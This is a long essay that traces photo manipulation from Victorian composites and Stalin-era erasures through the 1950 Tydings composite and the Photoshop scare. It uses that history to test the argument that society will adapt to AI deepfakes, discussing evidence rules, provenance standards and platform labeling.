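# Photo manipulation from Stalin's retouchers to Photoshop as a precedent for deepfakes

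## Doctored photographs before computers, and the Soviet erasures

People have faked photographs for almost as long as they have taken them. Victorian portrait studios slimmed their customers' waists, and Soviet publishers removed executed officials from group pictures. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now produce convincing pictures, films and voice recordings of things that never happened, and people arguing over how much harm these will do cite the older history. Some make the adaptation argument, that society adjusted to earlier faked photographs and will adjust to the new fakes in the same way. Their opponents reply that AI has changed the cost, scale and realism of faking, and that it gives guilty people an excuse to dismiss genuine recordings. How much the old cases can settle depends on details that supporters of the adaptation argument tend to leave out, such as who controlled the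 presses and whether anyone kept the original print.

Retouching means altering an existing photograph, by hand or by computer, to remove, add or change what it shows. A composite photograph combines parts of several photographs to look like a single shot. The two overlap, since a retoucher who cuts a man out may fill the gap with part of another photograph. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or voice recording of a person or event, made or altered with AI. Matthew Stamm, an engineer quoted in *These manipulated photos are the original political deepfakes* (Djangi, 2024), says the word first meant a video in which AI had swapped one person's face for another's, but that people now use it for many other AI fakes, including still images.

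### Early alarm

Fake photographs were common in photography's first decades and caused little concern. In 1857 the photographer George Washington Wilson cut out individual portraits, arranged them as a high-society crowd and photographed the arrangement. According to Smithsonian magazine's *What the History of 'Spirit Photography' Portends for the Future*, people then asked his gallerist when and where the group had met. Lawyers, meanwhile, put great trust in photographs. The American Museum of Photography reprints an 1869 law-journal article arguing that photographs come from natural forces, which generally "speak the truth without flattery or detraction".

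That same year, New York City prosecuted William Mumler, a former jewelry engraver who sold portraits showing a translucent dead relative near the sitter. Other photographers suspected double exposure, which combines two negatives on one sheet so that the fainter image looks like a ghost. Charles Case's account for HistoryNet traces the prosecution to a society of photographers who wanted to keep photography truthful. A science editor at the New York *World* took their complaint to the mayor, and a city marshal went to Mumler's studio posing as a customer. National Geographic's *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'* names the *World* as Mumler's opponent in court.

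Photographers explained to the judge how to fake a ghost, and the showman P. T. Barnum produced a spirit portrait of himself that he had staged. The judge said he was "morally convinced" of fraud but let Mumler go, because the prosecution had shown that such pictures could be faked but not which trick he had used. Earlier, in Boston, Mumler had been hurt when people recognized, without any technical test, that some of his spirits were neighbors who were still alive. The American Museum of Photography's *The Mumler Mystery* records that he never recovered from the $3,000 cost of his defense.

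By 1897 the *New-York Tribune* was listing "photographs do not lie" among the "exploded notions" of the age. The first attempt at a national law on doctored photographs in the United States came fifteen years later, prompted by souvenirs sold in Washington shops, which were composites showing tourists beside President William Taft. Officials pressed the shops to stop selling them. Then, in 1912, a fugitive wanted for human trafficking was found carrying one, which he had reportedly used to win his victims' trust. The Justice Department drafted a bill, and it was introduced on July 29 by Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who had reportedly come across a picture of himself with someone he had never met.

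The bill would have made it a crime to make, sell, publish or show a "fraudulent or untrue photograph" of anyone without their permission, punishable by up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $1,000. PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs* (2025) puts that fine at about $31,800 today. A Pennsylvania newspaper applauded the bill, but the magazine *American Photography* called it "indefensible" and predicted that it would expose photographers and publishers to endless blackmailing lawsuits. Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos* finds no sign that the Senate ever voted on it, and reports that Washington shops were soon selling fakes of the next president, Woodrow Wilson. The same article criticizes the bill as so broad that it covered harmless jokes, and says its backers never mentioned the harms already on record: a Chicago gang that sold fake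 nude pictures of society women in 1891, and blackmail with "indecent trick photographs" in 1905.

### The Soviet erasures

The most notorious faked photographs come from the Soviet Union under Joseph Stalin, who ruled from the late 1920s until his death in 1953. Much of what the public knows about them comes from David King, a designer and historian who collected more than 250,000 photographs, posters and journals and set altered pictures beside their originals in his book *The Commissar Vanishes* (1997). According to King in The Photographers' Gallery's *David King* (2005), Soviet retouchers spent long hours on complexions, much as Hollywood's did. Smallpox had scarred Stalin's face, and hiding the scars took skill with an airbrush, a small gun that sprays a fine mist of paint. During the Great Purges of the late 1930s, when the secret police arrested and shot a large part of the party's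 own leadership, publishers used the same tools to remove victims from photographs.

The historian Jessica Werneke told Djangi that the art departments of official journals and newspapers did most of this work. If a man stood at the edge of the picture, they could crop him out. Otherwise, a retoucher cut him out of a print with a scalpel and inked the cut edges, or sprayed over him until he merged with the background. Both cutting and spraying required the retoucher to invent whatever the man had blocked from view, and the famous cases differ mostly in how hard that was.

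In April 1937 Stalin walked beside the Moscow–Volga canal with Kliment Voroshilov, Vyacheslav Molotov and Nikolai Yezhov, the short man at the right who ran the secret police and presided over the mass executions. Yezhov then fell from favor himself, and the regime shot him in 1940. When the photograph appeared in print again he was missing. He had been standing against the canal, so the retoucher needed only more water. (Yezhov had also been commissar of water transport, as NewseumED's *Photographic Lies in Stalin's Russia* points out.)

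Abel Yenukidze was harder to remove. He had sat next to Molotov in a group portrait with Uzbek party leaders, with other men standing behind. One of Yezhov's firing squads killed him in the purges. In the original photograph he had blocked part of a man named Kodzhayev from view, so the retoucher who removed him had to invent the hidden part of Kodzhayev's suit.

The third picture had become an emblem of the revolution and was too famous to withdraw. It shows Vladimir Lenin on a wooden platform outside the Bolshoi Theatre in Moscow in 1920, rallying troops to fight Poland. Leon Trotsky stands beside the platform in uniform. After Stalin defeated Trotsky, publishers kept printing the photograph but replaced Trotsky and another fallen leader, Lev Kamenev, with a flight of wooden steps.

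Retouchers revised some pictures after each new purge, often until Stalin stood alone, according to Flewers's review of King's *The Commissar Vanishes*. They also moved surviving figures sideways to close gaps. In Mao's China, by contrast, successive versions of one Politburo photograph left the gaps visible, according to a review of King's book published by the Hoover Institution. Soviet art departments also added things to pictures. For Stalin's lying-in-state in 1953, the Soviet press ran a composite in which anxious Politburo members, taken from earlier photographs, gather around an enlarged corpse.

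Stalinist darkroom work was mostly petty, according to an essay excerpted by the history site Bunk, and the examples support this. It seldom suppressed dangerous secrets like the photograph in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that could "blow the Party to atoms". One magazine removed an attendant who had pointed Stalin the way at the 1930 party congress. Retouchers also removed Trotsky from his place next to Lenin, but this did not persuade Soviet readers that he had never lived, because the press went on denouncing him as an agent of Hitler. Others, including several members of Stalin's Politburo, did disappear completely from public mention for decades.

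Private owners also altered photographs, but for different reasons. The artist Alexander Rodchenko designed *Ten Years of Uzbekistan*, a celebratory album published in Russian in 1934 and in Uzbek in 1935. Stalin purged the Uzbek leadership in 1937, the album became illegal, and Rodchenko blotted out the faces in his own copy with thick India ink. King found that copy in 1984, and then took many years to find an undefaced one.

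Denis Skopin, a philosopher from St. Petersburg, has studied 57 such photographs, many of them from the archives of the Russian human rights organization Memorial. Their owners had scratched out, painted over or cut away the faces of people whom the state had declared enemies. The damage was obvious, so this was not forgery like the canal photograph. Skopin argues that the owners were purging the group shown in the picture, and that they kept the damaged print because belonging to the group mattered so much. History News Network's *A Historian of Photographic Defacement in the USSR Faces His Own Erasure* (2023) suggests another motive, which was to have proof of loyalty if the police came. Families tended instead to hide the change, by painting a curtain over a relative or turning a tsarist uniform into ordinary clothes, apparently to protect someone they loved.

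The evidence for these interpretations of motive is thin. In her review *Denis Skopin, La photographie de groupe et la politique de la disparition*, Frierson (2016) faults Skopin's earlier French-language book for relying almost entirely on one secondary history, when the files containing his photographs often also held letters and memoirs. She adds that surviving relatives often describe destroying every picture of an arrested person. The defaced prints are therefore what remains after a wider destruction of photographs, and they may not be typical.

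### Why the erasures worked, and how they came to light

The published fakes succeeded mainly because the party controlled the press and suppressed earlier versions. A Soviet reader who saw the canal photograph without Yezhov would find no rival version at the newsstand. Officials moved whole editions by denounced writers into closed sections of the state libraries or destroyed them. New Zealand Geographic's *Time machine* describes a "Summary List" of banned titles and large numbers of librarians who searched libraries, bookshops and private collections for them. Anyone who kept an earlier picture risked being accused of holding "anti-Soviet" material, so a citizen who remembered Yezhov at the canal had no proof and good reason to keep quiet.

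Under those conditions the workmanship hardly mattered, and much of it was bad. The Hoover Institution review calls the better fakes minor masterpieces for their time, but Flewers describes a picture in which two nonentities were crudely pasted over Trotsky and his wife, and a later pamphlet in which Leonid Brezhnev's head is twice its proper size, with a visible join under the chin. King wondered whether the crudeness was deliberate, either because the authorities wanted readers to notice an elimination and be afraid, or because a retoucher wanted to leave a trace of the vanished man as a reminder that he might return. It is at least as plausible that the work was poor because art departments had to revise the same pictures over and over, and no reader who spotted a bad join could complain about it in print. Flewers attributes the revisions themselves to the party's claim to be infallible.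 If the party now considered a past policy a crime, it also had to remove the people responsible from the record.

Soviet publishers kept altering photographs after Stalin's death. They removed Trotsky and Kamenev from another photograph of Lenin for a book published in 1967. In 1964, editors wanted to print a group photograph from the 1920s in a local party history. It showed Faizulla Khodzhayev, an Uzbek leader shot after a show trial in 1938, in the front row. The party was still preparing to clear his name, so showing him would anticipate an official decision, but removing him would soon look foolish. The editors hid most of his face behind a large beard that he had never worn.

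Comparison with earlier copies exposed the alterations. In the 1970s the British magazine *Spaceflight* printed two versions each of two Soviet photographs of cosmonauts; in the later versions, one man had faded into a pillar and another into an airplane window. King made such comparisons across a whole archive. But a surviving original can expose an alteration only if someone looks for it. The Hoover Institution review harshly criticizes Western specialists for failing to notice that men such as Yezhov, all members or candidate members of Stalin's Politburo, had vanished from view. It also warns that if only the altered version of one of these pictures had survived, researchers would doubtless have accepted it.

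That warning applies to the adaptation argument. We know only about the Soviet fakes that somebody caught, usually because another copy existed, and nobody can count the rest. The exposures also came late. Rodchenko inked his album in 1937, and King's book appeared sixty years later, after the state that made the fakes had collapsed. This doesn't seem like a society learning to cope with false pictures. However, the pictures probably caused little of the harm, since the arrests and the censorship would have done most of it without them.

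### A composite in a free election

An American Senate campaign used a doctored photograph in 1950, without the state apparatus behind the Soviet erasures. Millard Tydings, a Democratic senator from Maryland, had led an inquiry that found no basis for Senator Joseph McCarthy's claim that Communists filled the State Department. McCarthy's office then worked hard to elect Tydings's Republican opponent, John Marshall Butler. In the final days of the campaign, Butler's side distributed a four-page tabloid, *From the Record*. The photograph, at the bottom of the last page, appeared to show Tydings listening intently to Earl Browder, the Communist leader.

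The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Maryland Senatorial Election of 1950* (1951) describes how the picture was made. Garvin Tankersley, an assistant managing editor at the *Washington Times-Herald*, searched the newspaper's files and found real photographs of Tydings and Browder at Tydings's hearings, but the men weren't close enough together in any of them. So he chose a 1938 picture of Tydings listening to election returns and a 1950 picture of Browder. He had the Browder picture reversed so that the men would face each other, then had the two pictures trimmed, joined and rephotographed. The newspaper printed 500,000 copies of the tabloid and billed $1,440. A Baltimore printer distributed 303,206 of them, door to door and by mail, and disposed of most of the rest.

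The caption described Browder as "shown at left in this composite picture". The committee gave the caption little weight, because at first glance a viewer would take the image for a real photograph. Tydings answered in the press and on the radio on the eve of the vote, but Butler won by 43,111 votes.

The committee concluded that the tabloid as a whole had some effect on the vote but was not the dominant influence, and that nobody could measure the effect. Maryland voters were angry about a sales tax, and the state and the country were both leaning Republican. The composite also appeared in the same four pages as articles accusing Tydings of holding up arms for Korea, so even voters swayed by the tabloid might have been swayed by the text. Tankersley thought his picture effective, while Butler's own treasurer called the tabloid "stupid, puerile, and in bad taste". The historian David Kaiser,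 in Time's *Ted Cruz Is Not the First Politician to Cause Controversy*, stresses that Tydings's denial came too late to undo the picture. Kaiser also writes that almost no senator dared to oppose McCarthy for two years after Tydings's defeat. That fear followed from the defeat, however much or little the picture contributed to it.

A free press and a Senate inquiry established within months who had made the fake and how, which took decades in the Soviet Union, but the election result stood. The committee declined to recommend unseating Butler, reasoning that no rule had told candidates they could lose a seat for such conduct. His campaign manager pleaded guilty to breaking Maryland's election laws, but the offense was failing to report campaign money. The committee asked Congress to outlaw composites that misrepresent a candidate, including voice recordings and motion pictures as well as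 photographs.

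## The digital retouching scare and the case that society adapted

By the early 1980s a printer could make a composite like the Tydings picture on a computer. Large publishers were buying systems, the best known from the Israeli firm Scitex, that digitized photographs. They wanted to lay out pages faster and send finished pages to distant printing plants. An operator could also use these systems to cover an unwanted person with sky copied from an inch away, without leaving a join that readers could see.

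### The predictions

In July 1985 the *Whole Earth Review*, a small California magazine, ran a cover photograph of flying saucers over San Francisco. Two cartoonists had built the saucers from thrift-shop plates and bits of model kits, and technicians at a printing firm took six hours to merge them with a street scene. In the article behind the cover, "The End of Photography as Evidence of Anything", Brand, Kelly and Kinney begin with a speech by an imaginary lawyer. The other side has a photograph of his client in a motel bed with a woman who is not his wife. The lawyer doesn't say the photograph is fake. He says that it could be, that no one can prove it isn't, and that the judge must therefore exclude it, together with any film or tape. (A forgery would cost a few thousand dollars, he concedes, but his client is rich.)

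Most of the real alterations they had found were cosmetic. An Ohio bank had erased a rival's name from the skyline in its annual report and turned a parking lot into grass. *National Geographic* had moved one of the pyramids of Giza to fit its cover, and its editor told a complaining reader that a photographer standing slightly to one side would have got the same picture. Stewart Brand, who was not reassured, wrote that the magazine depended on printing pictures that were amazing but true. He bet that within a year it would have to promise in its pages never to alter the content of a photograph electronically.

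Kevin Kelly thought that the century of reliable photographs had been an anomaly. Readers would now have to treat a picture as they treat a sentence, which looks the same in ink whether it is true or false: "You can't trust the medium; you can only trust the source". He expected engineers to build machines that could test a photograph for tampering, but thought few people would own one. A handful of publications would therefore advertise their pictures as unaltered, much as grocers advertise organic apple juice, and readers would have to take their word for it. Jay Kinney feared that people would tire of trying to tell real from fake and give up, which would let whichever propagandists had the most powerful transmitters dominate.

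By the end of the decade, newspaper people were alarmed too. In *Photographs that lie*, Lasica (1989) quoted George Wedding, director of photography at the *Sacramento Bee*, who thought that the photograph "as a record of fact" might not exist in three or four years. Jack Corn of the *Chicago Tribune*, one of the first papers to buy a Scitex, called the change morally wrong. Nancy Tobin, art director of the *Asbury Park Press* in New Jersey, worried most about digital cameras, because they would leave no negative or print. King and others caught the Soviet retouchers by comparing photographs with earlier copies.

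In 1990, the year Adobe released Photoshop, *Newsweek* published "When Photographs Lie", which Jeffrey Westling of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes in Techdirt's *Deep Fakes* (2019). The magazine noted that China's leaders had tried to keep photographers from exposing their lies about the Beijing massacre of 1989, and predicted that in future such leaders "wouldn't even worry about photographers". This prediction has so far proved wrong. The Chinese government still censors photographs of the massacre, which it would have little reason to do if digital editing had made them worthless as evidence.

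### What happened in court

American courts had never required proof that a photograph could not be fake, so the imaginary lawyer was wrong about them. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a photograph needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is what the party says it is. Testimony from a witness who was there is usually enough.

Judges have also rejected arguments very close to the lawyer's, including in two cases that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) cites. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily a text message can be faked, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. In 2021 a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defense because the defense lawyer had told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

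Reason's *Before People Fretted About Fake Videos, People Fretted About Fake Photographs* (2018) credits Kelly with foreseeing that photographs would survive as evidence in court because people vouch for them. American courts did suffer a crisis of trust in which thousands of prisoners went free, but the cause was police officers and crime-lab workers who had proved dishonest or unreliable.

The lawyer's tactic worked better outside a courtroom, because no judge could order the accuser to give a reason for his suspicion. In January 1989 US Navy fighters shot down two Libyan MiGs over the Mediterranean. The American ambassador to the United Nations presented blurred photographs that he said showed one of the planes carrying missiles, and his Libyan counterpart called them "completely fake" and "directed in the Hollywood manner". If the pictures were genuine, this was an early attempt at the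 liar's dividend, the benefit of dismissing a real recording as fake. *Intention and Artifice* (Mitchell, 1994) points out that the charge was technically plausible, because anyone with a personal computer and some pictures of aircraft could have made such an image in minutes.

AI has reopened the question for the courts. On May 7, 2026, the Advisory Committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence concluded that deepfakes did not, for now, justify amending Rule 901, because few courts had had to deal with one. It is keeping a draft, Rule 901(c), ready in case that changes. Under the draft, a party who calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding, so the 1985 lawyer could not succeed just by saying "it could be fake." If the challenger met that test, the other side would have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than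 not authentic.

The second step would be a real change. The committee's draft note says a knowledgeable witness will not ordinarily be enough to meet the higher standard, because the witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for the real thing. Kelly's advice to trust the source assumed that an honest source would know whether an image was real.

The committee based its decision to wait partly on a survey. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that 15 of 931 federal judges had faced a deepfake challenge. The consultant Markus Brinsa adds that 45 percent of the judges replied and that most of the fifteen had seen only one such challenge. But the survey could count only fakes that somebody questioned. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated audiovisual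 material led to a federal indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and the committee learned of the case only because one judge mentioned it in a survey response. Nobody has established that AI made the material.

On October 15 the committee heard from a panel of experts in Boston. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in the future, and Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic material. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin is less worried. He argues in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that the existing rules already let courts deter and detect forgeries, including AI ones, and that the gap is in how they handle testimony about what an AI system concluded.

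A separate proposal, Rule 707, would address that gap by applying the reliability tests for expert witnesses to AI output, such as a facial-recognition match, that a party offers without an expert. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for more study in June 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

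### What happened in newsrooms

Most newspapers already forbade retouching news photographs when digital editing arrived, Lasica reported, and would dismiss anyone who faked one. But the *Orange County Register* turned the sky a smog-free blue in every outdoor photograph it ran of the 1984 Olympics. After an editor at the *Asbury Park Press* removed a man from the middle of a news picture and filled the hole with copied wall, the paper banned electronic tampering. Jan Adkins, the associate art director of *National Geographic*, told Lasica that the magazine would never again use the Scitex to move one of the Seven Wonders or delete anything unpleasant. Brand was right about the pressure on the magazine, whether or not his one-year deadline held.

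Newspapers enforced these rules. In 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* quickly dismissed a photographer who had digitally altered a picture from the Iraq War. Westling says it did so because its editors knew that a manipulated image would lose the paper its readers' trust.

Forensic methods also improved, in ways Kelly's interviewees had outlined. Loren Carpenter of Lucasfilm had told him in 1985 that an analyst could compare the fine background noise in different parts of a picture, since a patch from elsewhere would not match. Yet careful viewers have caught some well-known fakes without such tests. In 2006 bloggers noticed identical plumes in a Reuters photograph of smoke over Beirut, and the agency withdrew all 920 of the photographer's pictures from sale. He had copied parts of the image that were already copies, a mistake the 1985 article told operators to watch for.

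### Did people go on trusting photographs?

Westling says that the crisis of truth never came, but Kelly, looking back on the same decades, says that it did. In *The End of Video as Evidence of Anything*, Kelly (2008) writes that anyone can now retouch a picture and that a still image "is no proof of anything". He thought that people had moved their trust to video, but that amateurs with laptops could now fake that convincingly too.

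Kelly and Westling disagree less than it seems. Westling also accepts that nobody can still claim the camera never lies, and both describe viewers who give a photograph less weight on its own and ask where it came from. Westling regards this as good sense, while Kelly counts it as a loss of evidential value, meaning how much a recording should change a reasonable viewer's belief that what it shows took place. Neither cites a survey that measured trust in photographs before and after Photoshop. The claim that trust survived is therefore an inference from the continued use of photographs by courts and newspapers. Because these institutions have the strictest checks, their practice is weak evidence of what people came to think of a picture from a stranger.

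### Why no catastrophe came

In Westling's version of the adaptation argument, clumsy fakes and scandals taught people that photographs could be altered, so they paid more attention to who had published a picture, and publishers made rules to protect their reputations. He argues that society adapted without major legislation. He expects crude deepfakes made on phones to teach the same lesson, and wants lawmakers to hold back. He grants that far more people can make a deepfake than could use Photoshop in the 1990s, and that the internet spreads fakes much faster.

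The philosopher Dominic Lopes offered a different explanation in 2016. Digital tools made manipulation easy, he wrote, but people still trust photographs because the professions that use them as evidence consider manipulation unprofessional and punish it. This doesn't require the public to learn anything. Warning people about deepfakes is the remedy if Westling is right, but on Lopes's account it matters more whether the person making them could lose a job over it.

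*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) develops Lopes's idea into a reply to the philosopher Regina Rini, who argues that video has been valuable because viewers could use it to check what people say without trusting anyone. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers have always had to trust someone. Just as someone reading a thermometer relies on the people who designed, built and maintained it, someone looking at a news photograph relies on photographers and editors to follow their rules. People have always broken those rules, and deceptive deepfakes add to the rule-breaking. They therefore make recordings less reliable, which is bad, but they do not change the kind of knowledge people get from recordings.

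He tests this on the American press from the 1880s to the 1930s. At first, newspapers could not print photographs, so engravers copied them by hand and embellished them. Halftone printing, which reproduces a photograph as a pattern of tiny dots, made copying unnecessary, but the embellishment continued. Stephen Horgan, an engraver, wrote in 1884 that newspapers altered every photograph to some degree. By 1898 a photography editor could say that everybody fakes, and that year film-makers staged naval battles of the Spanish-American War with toy boats. If awareness of fakes could destroy trust in a medium, it should have done so then.

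Instead, journalists and news photographers changed their practices. Habgood-Coote relies on the historian Andie Tucher, who found that reporters changed first. In the 1880s, "faking" was a neutral word for adding invented color to a story. By the late 1890s, journalists wanted to be seen as professionals and had publicly committed themselves to facts, and they used the word as an insult. News photographers followed, calling colleagues who manipulated pictures "fakers". In the 1920s and 1930s, the *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing "composographs", composites of staged scenes from current scandals that often showed women in sexualized poses. Manipulation became less common only after that.

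This is much better evidence for the adaptation argument than anything in the Soviet story, because it happened in a free press and without a new law, since the 1912 bill never passed. But it took about half a century, and it depended on people who had editors and reputations. In Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), Habgood-Coote suggests attaching the same disgrace to making realistic deepfakes. That might restrain a photojournalist or a film studio, but it is hard to see how it would restrain someone posting anonymously. He was also reassured by the poor quality of most deepfakes in 2022, but Norder's statement to the evidence committee suggests that this reassurance no longer holds.

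The computer scientist Walter Scheirer and the historian Daniel Immerwahr argue that most fakes are not meant to fool anyone. Scheirer, who studies media forensics at the University of Notre Dame, had his students search the internet for AI-doctored videos. They found "memes all the way down", he said in To the Best of Our Knowledge's *Stop worrying about deepfakes*. In *A History of Fake Things on the Internet*, he compares memes, which are jokes and images that people alter as they pass them on, to Greek vases on which a painter has swapped the hero Heracles for a satyr. He argues that memes are not lies, because their makers are usually retelling a shared story and not immediately trying to deceive anyone. Notre Dame Magazine's *Having Coffee With . . . Walter Scheirer* lists the Photoshop fears of the 1990s among the technology scares that he thinks fizzled.

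Immerwahr agrees that deepfakes have caused little of the predicted harm, but for a gloomier reason. The New Yorker's *We've Been Wrong to Worry About Deepfakes (So Far)* summarizes his argument that emotion drives politics more than evidence does, and that people don't need a convincing fake to believe what they already believe.

The proportion of fakes that are jokes is a poor guide to how much harm fakes do. Scheirer's students could collect only videos they recognized as doctored, so they would have missed any that fooled them. Harm can also come from a single picture, such as the Tydings composite. And a fake can do harm without deceiving anyone. Habgood-Coote wrote in 2023 that the most common deepfakes were pornographic videos with another woman's face swapped in, which hardly anyone took for real footage.

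### Harms that outlasted the scare

Photoshop's best-documented damage was also of a kind that the alarmed editors of the 1980s had mostly overlooked. In June 1994 *Time* put O. J. Simpson's police photograph on its cover, darkened so heavily that his skin looked much darker than it was. *Newsweek* ran the unaltered photograph, and shoppers saw the two covers side by side. *Time* said it had made an artistic choice with no racial meaning. Westling fairly counts the outcry as part of the public's education, but it depended on the luck of the original being on sale at the same time.

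Fashion magazines retouched cover models for years because more attractive covers sold better. Health organizations warned that the pictures spread an unrealistic standard of beauty and contributed to eating disorders. Westling also cites this as a case of growing awareness, and families probably did learn what the software could do. But the retouching continued, and a teenager can know that a picture is retouched and still feel worse after looking at it. Since October 2017, France has required advertisers to label commercial photographs that have been digitally edited to make a model's body look thinner or thicker.

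So Westling is right that photographs remained usable in courts and newspapers without any major new law on digital editing. But his claim that society adapted "on its own" is too strong even for courts and newspapers. Judges had evidence rules older than Photoshop and could overturn a judgment when a lawyer claimed without grounds that a photograph was fake, and editors could fire people for altering photographs. Nobody had comparable power over advertisers who slimmed a model's waist, and public awareness did not end that kind of retouching.

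## The case that deepfakes differ from earlier fakes

For years, anyone who wanted to fool a large audience with Photoshop needed skill and, usually, a publisher. People who reject the adaptation argument say that AI and social media have removed both requirements. They add that AI can fake video and voices, which people had used to check photographs.

### Cost and skill

The imaginary lawyer of 1985 expected one forged photograph to cost a few thousand dollars. Brand and colleagues noted that the equipment cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run and was mostly in large printing plants. By 2024 a home computer and a Photoshop subscription at $263.88 a year were enough, but the work was still fiddly. Jess Weatherbed's *Hello, you're here because you said AI image editing was just like Photoshop* (The Verge, 2024) lists the steps needed to make someone look like a drug user. The faker has to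 find pictures of drug equipment shot from the right angle in the right light, cut them out, match their color and exposure to the new scene, and add shadows and reflections. Weatherbed's colleague Chris Welch got the same result on a Google Pixel 9 phone by tapping part of a photograph and typing a request for a "medical syringe filled with red liquid" and a few other items. The software handled the lighting and the texture of the rug in the picture.

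Video soon became as easy. Swapping a face in a video once took hours and expertise, according to The Decoder's *The long-predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2*. By late 2025, OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 could produce a realistic clip of up to 25 seconds, with sound, from a single line of text. Users in 2026 can also start from an existing picture. One of the test clips in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms label AI content, came from a quick-animate function in Elon Musk's chatbot Grok.

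The main remaining obstacle is what the company running the tool will allow. Columbia University's Tow Center prompted six generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* reports that Grok allowed anything, ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half the figures, and Sora was highly restrictive.

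Weatherbed argues that fakes used to be rare because manipulating photographs took time and skill, so people had no reason to inspect every photograph they saw.

The best reply is that people with money could always make fakes. Brand conceded in 1985 that anyone who wanted a compromising picture of a politician could already use an airbrush, darkroom tricks or posed actors. Stalin's publishers had art departments, and Butler's campaign in Maryland had the help of a newspaper. The philosopher Tom Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, argues that whether people believe a political fake does not depend mainly on its technical quality. Someone can mislead people by slowing down or speeding up a genuine video, which Matthews and Kidd call a "shallowfake" in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, or by putting a false caption on an unedited old photograph.

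Some fakers don't need anyone to believe the fake. In January 2018 a Reddit user asked for a fake gay sex video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, whose government had been accused of killing gay men. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) reproduces the post, in which the user wrote, "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done". Apparently nobody made the video.

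This reply applies to governments and well-funded campaigns, but not to a schoolchild with a grudge or a small-time swindler, who had no skilled retouchers before and now needs only a phone. Cheap fakes therefore let more kinds of people make them, and probably widen the range of victims too, since few people had reason to spend thousands of dollars faking a picture of someone unknown.

### Scale

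The professional norms that restrained newspaper photographers don't apply to someone who posts a video on TikTok. Rini adds that machine learning makes it possible to mass-produce fakes. A government could flood the internet with conflicting false videos of the same event, as some already do with false news stories. None of the videos would have to convince anyone, because people who see enough garbage stop trying to assess it and believe whatever fits their worldview. Jay Kinney feared something similar in 1985.

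Defenders of the adaptation argument can answer that platforms can do some of an editor's work. Platforms can ban deceptive fakes, as Facebook said it would in early 2020 (with an exception for parody and satire), and they can label AI content. They have to recognize this material first, and the technology industry mainly plans to do that with provenance records.

A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that states which device or program made the file and how it was edited. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. When a camera or an AI generator produces a picture, its software computes a short digital fingerprint of the image, adds a statement of where the picture came from, and signs both with a secret key. A certificate links that key to a known signer. Editing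 programs can add their own signed entries. Anyone can later use software to recompute the fingerprint and check the signature. If someone has changed the picture without adding an entry, the fingerprints will not match. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign pictures this way, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

A valid provenance record establishes a file's history, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that this doesn't show the picture truthfully represents an event. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene like any other.

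A missing record establishes almost nothing, because records are easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot. In *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a reporter for The Decoder found that Sora's download button preserved the record, while right-clicking on the same video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that removing a record would be self-defeating only if people treated every file without one as suspicious. That would be fair only if nearly all cameras, programs and websites supported the system. Otherwise, genuine footage from a protester's old phone would also be suspect.

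Websites are a long way from that. In October 2025 the Washington Post posted a Sora video to eight social platforms. Its article *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the provenance record and only YouTube gave users any notice. That notice, "Altered or synthetic content", appeared in a description that viewers had to click to open.

Platforms can still read a record before they discard it and add a label. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested this in the same month with 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled 169. Indicator ran a second test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. According to its article *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about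 a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 and was the only platform that had not improved.

One problem is that companies don't read one another's marks on AI-made files. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reports in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* that Pinterest picked up OpenAI's records but not Google's. The generators are doing better at adding marks. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, test files from Meta, CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway all carried some machine-readable sign that AI had made them.

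Some companies also hide a watermark in the image itself. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that a good watermark survives more editing than attached data does and can help recover a lost provenance record. But fact-checkers currently have to upload a suspect picture to each AI company's checking tool. According to IPTC (2026), a European Union code of practice from June 2026 should let outsiders automate those checks, although RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) cautions that social media platforms may not build in every tool.

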